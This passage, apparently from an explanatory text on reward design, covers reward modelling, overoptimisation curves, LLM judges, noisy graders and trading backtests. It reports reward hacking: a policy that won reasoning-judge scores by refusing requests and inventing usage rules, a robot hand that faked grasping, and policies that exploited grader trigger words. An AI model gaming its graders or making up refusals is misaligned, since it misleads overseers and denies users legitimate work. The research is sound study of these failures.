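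Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a remedy for this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They searched for levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable return and trained on those more often. If a few levels have the coin somewhere unusual, an agent that always runs right will do very badly on them, so the search keeps selecting them. In grid worlds, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal than training on randomly chosen levels did, though it did not always succeed. The method needs a generator that sometimes produces such levels, and a designer who has not noticed that the coin is always on the right may not build one.

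### A correct reward and a poor policy

Simulations with known solutions can also rule out the reward as the cause of a failure. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) studies a brokerage model that had already been solved exactly. The broker takes orders from a trader with private information about where the price is going and from clients without it. Each order leaves the broker holding or owing shares. The broker can offset these positions on the open market, but trading quickly is expensive and trading slowly leaves it exposed to price changes. The best trading speed at any moment is a weighted sum of five quantities, including the broker's and the informed trader's holdings, and the solution gives the weights.

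Wong and Campajola used the PPO algorithm to train the agent to do the broker's job. They derived its reward from the broker's payoff and checked by exact calculation that the two matched, apart from price movements that average out to zero. They also confirmed that dividing time into small steps barely changed the best policy. After training each agent for four million steps, they tested it on simulated market paths they hadn't used to train it or to choose which version to keep.

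Without uninformed clients, a simple network came fairly close to the known solution. When these clients placed random orders, the simple network failed, averaging −7.06 compared with 0.13 for the known solution. A network with memory averaged −39.19. When Wong and Campajola hid the informed trader's holdings and signal, the simple network's average fell to −21.68. A conventional controller that estimated the hidden quantities from past orders still earned 0.13, so the necessary information was available.

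The simple network could probably represent a good policy. When the researchers trained it directly on the correct actions, it learned to imitate them closely, and it stayed close to them when it controlled the simulation. However, they tested this only in the easier version without uninformed clients.

Wong and Campajola also tested PPO's critic, a second network that predicts how much reward remains. PPO uses these predictions to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The critic predicted returns well overall, accounting for 93% of their variation in one set of runs. In 120 situations, the researchers then used it to pick the better of two fairly similar trading speeds and checked its answer against an average over 32 simulated continuations. The answers matched 51.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. Although the critic could tell good situations from bad ones,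 it could not reliably tell which of two similar actions was better. This is a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure, because PPO also learns from the rewards it actually receives.

Reward shaping did not solve the problem, even in an unusually favourable form. The researchers used the exact value of each state under the known solution as the potential, which makes the expected reward at each step

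−c × (chosen speed − best speed)²

where c is a positive number that depends on the time. The agent therefore received immediate feedback on every action, and the shaping theorem guaranteed that the best policy had not changed. The average payoff rose by 1.57, but with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, so there may have been no improvement at all. Shaping also increased the random variation in the reward at each step by about 75%, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

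By contrast, multiplying every reward by 100 lowered the average payoff from −5.75 to −34.99 and made all five training runs worse, even though it does not change the ranking of policies. A designer who didn't know that the ranking was unchanged might conclude from the drop that the new reward described the task badly.

In most trading problems nobody has an exact solution, so a payoff of −7 could equally be due to a bad reward, a bad algorithm or a market with no profit to be made. Where a solved model exists, Wong and Campajola suggest using it as a starting point. They fixed the known policy, halved the cost of trading, and let PPO learn only a small correction. All five runs improved, but on average they closed only 2.2% of the gap to the new best policy. When the cost was unchanged or raised by half, PPO made no reliable difference.

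## Experiments with rewards learned from human judgements

In the brokerage model, researchers could derive the correct reward from the broker's payoff. Nobody can do this for helpful answers or considerate driving, but people can usually say which of two examples they prefer. Reward modelling turns these preferences into a reward function.

### From comparisons to a reward

Paul Christiano and colleagues established the modern form of the method in 2017. People compare pairs of outputs, and designers fit a reward model to these comparisons and train a policy on it. People then compare some of the new policy's outputs, and the cycle repeats.

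Most reward models rely on a formula for noisy choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the model's scores for the two outputs. If the outputs are whole runs, such as two spacecraft landings, each score is the sum of the predicted rewards over the run. Fitting the model means minimising its cross-entropy, which for one comparison is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

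If the model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a person prefers A. The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the choice, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. With a step size of 0.5, a choice of A raises A's score by 0.155 and lowers B's by the same amount, and the predicted probability of A rises to 0.75. If 100 people compare the two answers and 69 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a difference of 0.8. Disagreement between judges is therefore useful, because it determines how far apart the scores should be.

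Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the comparison unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank two treatments or two answers without indicating that both are unacceptable.

The designer no longer has to choose weights, but the data must now specify the task. In Liu, Shi and Sun's running example, a person judged answers to the question of who is president of South Africa. One answer was just "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. The person preferred a longer answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The label does not record whether the person preferred it for its accuracy, length or caution, and a model fitted to many such labels may learn any mixture of the three.

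Judges can also be mistaken about what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand from Christiano's project that learned to win the comparisons by only appearing to grasp a ball.

### The true score rises, then falls

Measuring what happens as a policy leaves the range of outputs on which its reward model was trained requires judging the policy at many points during training, which is expensive with human judges. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, itself trained on human judgements. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

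They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

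| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α / 2β | α / β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β ln d) | e^(α/β − 1) | e^(α/β) |

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, for instance, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90 at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls to zero at about 148. Ordinary noise would shrink the gain but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to unfamiliar outputs.

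The form of the best-of-n curve, chosen from data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a large improvement, which training four times on the same comparisons did not.

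A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. This differs from Pan and colleagues' simulations, in which larger networks often exploited a faulty reward that smaller ones did not. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so the disagreement may not mean much.

Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results give little reason to prefer the formula's logarithm.

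The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have since proved an upper limit on the gain, in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2m)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and m is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a designer should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of m. The second term is 7.6 with 1,000 relevant comparisons and 9.9 with 10,000, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

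In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. In repeat tests with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, the rule still accounted for about 95% of the variation in peak scores. This is encouraging, but the noise followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which mostly reverses the labels of closely matched pairs. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

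### Judges that share blind spots

All these curves depend on a language model used in place of human judges, and that model may have the same weaknesses as the reward model under test. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, the gold score will keep rising after human readers would have noticed a decline, and the experiment will put the peak too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that reward models' errors are correlated. They also warned that their curves might not hold once policies could actively manipulate a reward model, though they thought their own policies were too weak to do so.

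Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, rather than a Qwen model, because they were training smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying the gold judge's. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

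Policies trained with the immediate judges followed the familiar pattern, with the small judge's scores rising while the gold judge's fell. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge as well, which would normally count as success. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy earned these scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. It did this even though the researchers had already added a rule to the judging instructions to discourage answers written to win high scores.

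The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark, a policy built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. So the objection is correct, at least for reasoning judges, and using a judge from another model family does not fully answer it. Small judges trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning may have picked up its weaknesses, since those trained without that reasoning did not produce such high-scoring policies.

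Other recent work has the same problem in a milder form. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge and the proxies all come from the Qwen3 family, and the paper notes that part of its measured advantage may reflect shared habits instead of human preference. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) compared judges with a human on 48 claim-source pairs. The judge from the same family as the system under test disagreed with the human nine times about whether a source supported a claim, and in seven of those cases it was too lenient. An outside judge agreed with the human equally often on that question but was stricter. This evidence is weak because it comes from one annotator and few pairs.

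Using human judges throughout would settle the matter, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that human evaluation is too slow and expensive to track a training run, and that nearly all studies of overoptimisation use synthetic judges. The rise and fall is well established, because shared errors would tend to hide the fall rather than create it. The location of the peak is much less certain, so a cautious designer should stop well before it.

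### Staying close and asking again

The most common safeguard subtracts a KL penalty from the learned reward. The usual justification, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, is that the penalty keeps the policy near the outputs on which the reward model was trained. For a single answer, the policy that best balances reward and penalty has a simple form:

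new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy gives an answer 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it 2 points above the only alternative. With τ = 1, the new policy gives that answer 45% of the time. With τ = 0.5, it does so 86% of the time. If the reward model has overrated the answer, a stronger penalty limits the damage but still moves the policy in the wrong direction.

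This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Training with the penalty ended at a smaller distance, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without it. They warned that the result might depend on their settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues also saw no benefit from the penalty. Early stopping takes less compute, but the designer has to know when to stop and can't tell from the proxy score, which is still rising at that point.

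Fresh comparisons can correct the reward model's mistakes instead of just limiting their effect. If a designer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds and relabels between them, Gao and colleagues' curve implies an extra gain of

β × d × ln k

In the earlier example, where one round peaks at 0.90, the formula predicts that four rounds covering the same distance would reach 2.14. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. The formula also ignores practical choices that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines, such as whether each round restarts from the original policy and whether designers keep only the latest comparisons. Relabelling also does not correct errors that the judges make consistently, so more rounds with the same camera angle would not have taught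 the robot hand to grasp the ball.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another approach is to detect when a reward model's scores are unreliable. Designers can train several models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and put less trust in scores that vary widely between models. Suppose three models score one answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 and another 1.0, 3.6 and 5.0. The second answer has the higher average, 3.2 against 3.0, but training the policy on the lowest score strongly favours the first, 2.9 against 1.0. Thomas Coste and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles do not eliminate the problem, because models with similar training often make the same errors.

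Language-model judges have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. In one study, a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between models with disagreement between people. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

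μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average of several estimates of the action's long-run value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the spread of the annotators' rewards. The other symbols are weights (α and β have nothing to do with the overoptimisation curves). With λ = 2, α = β = 0.5 and both spreads equal to 1, the agent divides the estimate by 3. An uncertain action worth 9 then scores 3 and loses to a certain one worth 4.

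Singha tested the method in grid worlds containing traps that give a reward but are harmful. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, an ordinary deep Q-learning agent visited them about 4,290 times in its last 100 runs, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. In a smaller test, estimating uncertainty from model disagreement and annotator disagreement without using it to discount values lowered visits only slightly, from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting for annotator disagreement alone lowered them to 9, for model disagreement alone to 4, and for both to roughly zero.

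These results are much weaker than the headline figure suggests. The annotators were three simple programs that Singha wrote to disagree about the traps. Real annotators may all like the same misleading answer, and σₕ would then be zero where the agent needs a warning. The agent also avoided the traps without succeeding at the task. Its average true return was −4.0, which is better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still negative in a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true returns, but its averages of 9.1 and −4.0 imply a gap of 13.1.

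The formula has a more basic flaw when values are negative. An uncertain action worth −9 scores −3 after division by 3, so the agent prefers it to a certain action worth −4. Subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty would avoid this. The paper also treats returns of about 350 in a simulated walking task as evidence of exploitation, though well-trained agents normally earn thousands by walking. The grid-world experiments show that discounting can work when disagreement marks the right places, but they provide no evidence that it does so with real people.

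### A loss that tolerates wrong labels

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few badly wrong labels can pull hard on a reward model. Muslimani and colleagues propose an alternative called Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the alignment score they had tested with practitioners. For two runs with predicted returns G₁ and G₂, the loss is

L = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. Suppose the model rates the first run 5 points higher but the label favours the second. The cross-entropy is about 5, and its gradient is 0.99, close to the maximum. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC loss is almost 2, its maximum, and its gradient is only 0.0002. In effect, training gives up on that label. This is sensible if the label is a slip, but harmful if the model is wrong and the person is right.

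Muslimani and colleagues prove that label noise does not change which reward function is best under this loss, given three conditions. Each pair's label must have less than a 50% chance of being flipped, α must tend to infinity, and some reward function available to the model must rank every pair correctly. The reasoning is short. The losses for the two possible labels always add up to 2, so if a pair's label flips with probability η, its expected loss is

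(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

Noise therefore only reduces the weight of each pair. If some reward function has zero loss on every pair, it remains the best whatever the weights are.

These conditions are hard to meet. The theorem concerns expected loss, which a designer with a few hundred labels can only estimate. As α tends to infinity, the loss becomes a step function, which has no useful gradient, so any practical version uses a finite α and loses the full guarantee. The 50% condition fails if most people misjudge a particular kind of pair, as they would with the robot hand. In the limit, the loss also depends only on how the two runs are ordered, so unless some comparisons involve a gamble, a driving reward whose crash penalty is far too small can still have zero loss.

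The table compares policies trained on the two kinds of reward model, and on each task's own hand-written reward.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

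Only the difference on Gran Turismo is statistically significant. The Lunar Lander models learned from the single expert's comparisons in the earlier user study, while the Reacher and Hopper models learned from thousands of pairs derived from six or seven people's ratings. On all three tasks, learned rewards of either kind did much worse than the hand-written ones, so the choice of loss was not the main problem.

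In Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, Soft-TAC also led to fewer unfinished laps, with an average of 1.2 across 552 cars compared with 11.0 for cross-entropy. But the labels came from lap times, not people, and the models had only one weight to learn, the reward for progress along the track. The learned weight was 0.5 with cross-entropy and 7.0 with Soft-TAC, compared with a default of 1.0. With cross-entropy, one group of pairs, which the model could not fit, cancelled out the influence of the rest. This illustrates the mechanism well, but a designer could have found the better value by trying a few numbers.

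A harder test in the same game used 118 comparisons to teach aggressive or timid racing. The aggressive Soft-TAC policy left the track significantly more often than the aggressive cross-entropy policy but did not overtake significantly more often. The timid Soft-TAC policy had fewer collisions than a policy trained on the default reward but finished in a worse position. Soft-TAC therefore produced more distinct styles but did not improve the racing.

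### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers who have written a reward by hand can also avoid taking it literally. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one for the training environments. The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour there:

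P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

Here β measures how careful the designer is. The model is similar to Bradley–Terry, except that the noisy choice is between reward functions. Given the reward function the designer chose, Bayes' rule then gives a range of plausible true rewards.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot on maps with roads and grass, and writes a reward that penalises grass rather than one that rewards it. With β = 1, the designer would write the penalty with probability 0.88 if grass is truly bad by, say, 2 points a trip, but with probability only 0.12 if it is truly good by the same amount. The penalty is therefore strong evidence that grass is bad.

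The robot then meets lava, which appeared on none of the training maps and has a weight of zero in the written reward. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the zero is no evidence of its true value. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, a robot that maximises the average reward still treats it as worth zero and takes a shortcut across it. The robot will go round only if it also plans cautiously, for instance by considering the worst plausible reward. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid-world experiments, combining the inference with cautious planning mostly kept the robot out of the lava.

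A cautious robot will also avoid new terrain that is safe. The method also needs a list of possible true rewards and a description of the world that distinguishes lava from road. It protects against features missing from the training environments, but if a designer trains on maps full of lava and forgets to penalise it, the robot will treat lava as harmless.

### Training with unreliable automatic graders

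For mathematics and programming, many researchers skip the reward model and use a grader that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The grader may be a set of software tests, another language model, or a rule that compares the answer with a key. All three kinds make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

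If the errors are random, a single number predicts much of what happens:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

J is the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer. If a grader rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.6. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training under such errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when J is zero, and collapse when J is negative. The results in its programming experiments matched these predictions, although accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J.

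Studies in the review differed greatly in how much random error training tolerated. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, the model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing only 10% of individual grades lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 points.

The Qwen result needs particular caution. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on the same test when its rewards were random and by 29.1 points when they were correct. It had probably seen the test's problems before, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

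Systematic errors are different because a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by adding faults to a perfect grader for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps. With the perfect grader, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

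Wrongly rejecting correct answers did surprisingly little harm, even when the grader rejected everything in English. Almost every correct answer failed at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that confused the program identifying the language. Training still worked because some correct answers could earn a reward. If a grader rejects every answer to one kind of question, the policy can learn nothing from those questions.

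Wrongly accepting answers was much more dangerous. When the grader accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", OLMo stopped improving at 64.3% correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the text that tended to accompany each word. Answers beginning with "Certainly" usually went on to work through the problem normally, while answers mentioning Python tended to contain imitation code followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded bad arithmetic.

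They measured this by averaging the true advantage of answers that contain a trigger. An answer's true advantage is its true reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two of four answers are correct, each wrong one has an advantage of −1. In tests with many three-token phrases, common triggers with a negative average advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear before they did any harm.

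The grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. They then halved this range by accepting only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the errors all pushed the policy in one direction.

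Real graders produce similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a language-model judge that accepted stock openings; 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some loopholes do little harm, however. In one programming study, weak tests accepted about 15% of the samples that stricter tests rejected, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed because the policy did not learn to produce more of the faulty programs.

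The best repair depends on the kind of error. When rules reject too many answers, a small language model can recheck only the rejected ones. In one study, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. For judges that accept too many answers, researchers retrained a judge on phrases known to fool it. This prevented all eight collapses in their tests, but a new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

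Egashira and colleagues also used the perfect grader for some steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect grader for one step in ten was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect grader.

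## Trading agents tested on historical prices

Profit leaves out things that investors care about and reflects luck as well as skill, so trading does not fully avoid the problem of unreliable graders, even though the account balance shows how much money the agent has made. Researchers also usually measure profit in a backtest, where the agent's orders cannot affect the past prices.

### What profit leaves out

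The simplest reward is the change in the portfolio's value at each step, which trains the agent to maximize only the average outcome. Suppose a bet raises the stake by half with probability 0.6 and halves it otherwise. The average gain is 10%, so the agent stakes everything every time. After 100 bets, its average wealth is about 13,800 times its starting wealth, but that average comes from a few very lucky runs, and the median outcome is a loss of 97%.

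Investors therefore often use the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. This also has a weakness as a reward. Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MadEvolve* that a strategy can raise the ratio by trading only on its most confident signals, which may earn very little money.

Trading fees are easy to subtract, but a large order also moves the price against the trader, and this market impact is harder to model. In a common model, the impact cost per dollar traded grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large has twice the cost per dollar and eight times the total cost. Suppose a strategy gains $100 before impact and loses $20 to it. At four times the size, it gains $400 and loses $160. At 25 times the size, it gains and loses $2,500, leaving no profit. In a backtest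 that ignores impact, profit keeps growing with size, so the agent learns to trade as much as the rules allow.

### A composite reward, term by term

Many designers combine several financial measures in one reward. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, use four, with weights w₁ to w₄:

reward = w₁ × annualised return − w₂ × downside deviation + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio

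Two of the terms divide by beta (β), which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to rise 0.5% when the market rises 1%. The table shows each term for a portfolio that returns 12% a year with a beta of 1, when the market returns 10% and the risk-free rate is 2%.

| Term | Definition | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised return | Growth per year | Make money | 0.12 |
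| Downside deviation | Typical size of daily losses, here 0.8% | Avoid losses | −0.008 |
| Differential return | Average daily return above the benchmark's, divided by β | Beat the market | 0.00008 |
| Treynor ratio | (Annualised return − risk-free rate) / β | Earn more per unit of market risk | 0.10 |

Two terms are yearly figures and the other two are daily, so with equal weights the risk penalty hardly matters. If the agent doubles every position by investing idle cash, the first term gains 0.12, while the penalty grows by only 0.008. w₂ would have to be 15 times w₁ to cancel that gain. The paper mentions that designers may rescale the terms, but this amounts to choosing weights.

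Dividing by beta causes a worse problem, because the agent controls beta. Suppose it bets against the market, loses 8% in the year and has a beta of −0.5. Its Treynor ratio is (−0.08 − 0.02) / −0.5, or +0.20. With equal weights and the same downside deviation, this portfolio earns a higher reward than one that gains 5% with a beta of 1. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays between 0.3 and 3, but they also describe an agent that can take short or neutral positions, and a neutral position has a beta of about zero.

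The paper trains an agent for each setting of the weights on a grid and chooses among the settings by comparing results on historical data. If the weights add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, there are 286 settings, any of which could do well by chance. The paper doesn't say which period was used to choose the weights and which to test them. It reports a 36.4% annual return from trading Broadcom shares and compares this with the S&P 500's average of 10–12%, but simply holding Broadcom would be a more useful comparison.

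Adding more reward terms gives the designer more to tune. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) uses eleven. The main term is profit after costs, with a weight of 1, but another penalises the same costs again at 0.1 and a third penalises frequent trading at 0.02. As Saidd added terms in stages, the Sharpe ratio went from 0.41 with profit alone to 0.24, 0.69, 0.41 and then 0.77 with all eleven. Saidd trained each version once and tested it on the prices used for training, leaving a year of held-out data unused. These changes could easily be chance. The reported ratios are also uncertain, since the final agent's stated return of 14.8% a year and volatility of 4.1% would give a ratio of about 3.6, not 0.77.

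### Luck and the length of the record

An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard error of roughly 1/√y. After one year, a strategy with no skill has about a 16% chance of showing a ratio above 1. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero.

Choosing the best of many strategies makes this worse, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, proposed a minimum backtest length to allow for it. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, explain the idea. If N strategies have no skill, the best one's annualised Sharpe ratio is on average

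expected best ratio ≈ E[max_N] / √y

where E[max_N] is the expected maximum of N standard normal numbers. The shortest record on which a ratio of S exceeds this value is therefore

minimum years = (E[max_N] / S)²

For a ratio of 1, the minimum is about 5 years after 50 trials and 10.5 years after 1,000. This is a low standard, because at exactly the minimum length the best of N worthless strategies still reaches S on average. The formula also assumes independent trials, but two rules that differ only in using a 50-day or a 51-day average are almost the same trial. The biggest practical obstacle is that nobody outside the project knows N. Bailey and colleagues note that analysts rarely report how many versions they tried.

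Sun and Lyuu simulated 800 days of a random walk, on which no trading rule has a positive expected profit, and searched for the best rule of the form "buy on a certain day of the month and hold for so many days". The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 over the first 400 days because the price happened to rise during its holding periods. Over the next 400 days, its Sharpe ratio was about −1.02.

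A good result that disappears when the settings change slightly is a warning sign of overfitting. Sun and Lyuu found such results when they tested moving-average rules on a random walk, where the best rule had made only four trades. They also trained a neural network to generate artificial price histories, so that a designer could test a rule on many histories instead of one. In simulated markets, testing on these histories led to the same verdict as testing on histories from the true process for 73% to 100% of rules. With real prices, however, the network has only one history to learn from and may reproduce its chance patterns.

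*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of trading agents built on language models, many of which did not report simple precautions. Only 50 reported splitting their data in time order, and only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

### Splitting the past

In a walk-forward test, the agent trains on one period and trades in the next. The designer then moves both periods forward and repeats. *AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) trains an agent on 36 months of share prices, uses the next six months to decide when to stop training, and tests the agent on the six months after that. Moving forward six months at a time gives 22 separate tests covering 2014 to 2024. The paper retrains the agent from scratch each time and repeats every test with nine random starting points.

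The agent is meant to profit whether the market rises or falls. Its reward is the return above the market index divided by the portfolio's volatility, minus penalties for turnover and for correlation with the index. The correlation penalty subtracts the signed correlation, so a portfolio that always moved opposite to the market would earn a bonus. The agent did not exploit this loophole, perhaps because a separate rule forced it to balance its long and short positions. Its correlations with seven stock indices ranged from −0.02 to 0.15.

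Its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.25 after costs, compared with 0.70 for the best conventional alternative in each market. These results are less convincing than the testing procedure. The highest ratio, 1.63, came from Shanghai, where Belyakov used a list of companies from February 2025 for the whole decade, which leaves out companies that had disappeared by then. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.48 across the six-month tests and restarts, but luck alone should give a six-month Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. It also reports a maximum loss of 67% from holding the S&P 500, although the index's largest fall in those years was about a third, in 2020.

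A walk-forward test still follows only one sequence of events. Combinatorial cross-validation gets more comparisons from the same history. The designer divides the record into N blocks and trains an agent for every way of holding out k of them. With five blocks and two held out, there are ten splits, and each block appears in four validation sets. But some agents train on April's prices and are then tested on February's, so they learn from information that no trader would have had in February.

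### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that simply holding out some data is unreliable for investment backtests. They instead measure how often the selection process fails. The designer divides the record into an even number of blocks, picks the strategy that performs best on half of them, and checks its rank on the other half, repeating this for every possible split. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median in the second half.

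Suppose four strategies earn these profits in four periods:

| Strategy | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | −3 | 7 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | −2 | −3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

There are six ways to choose two periods for selection and leave two for testing:

| Periods for selection | Winner | Profit in selection | Profit in test | Rank in test |
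|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 10 | −6 | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 5 | −1 | 4th |
| 1 and 4 | A | 7 | −3 | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | C | 7 | −7 | 4th |
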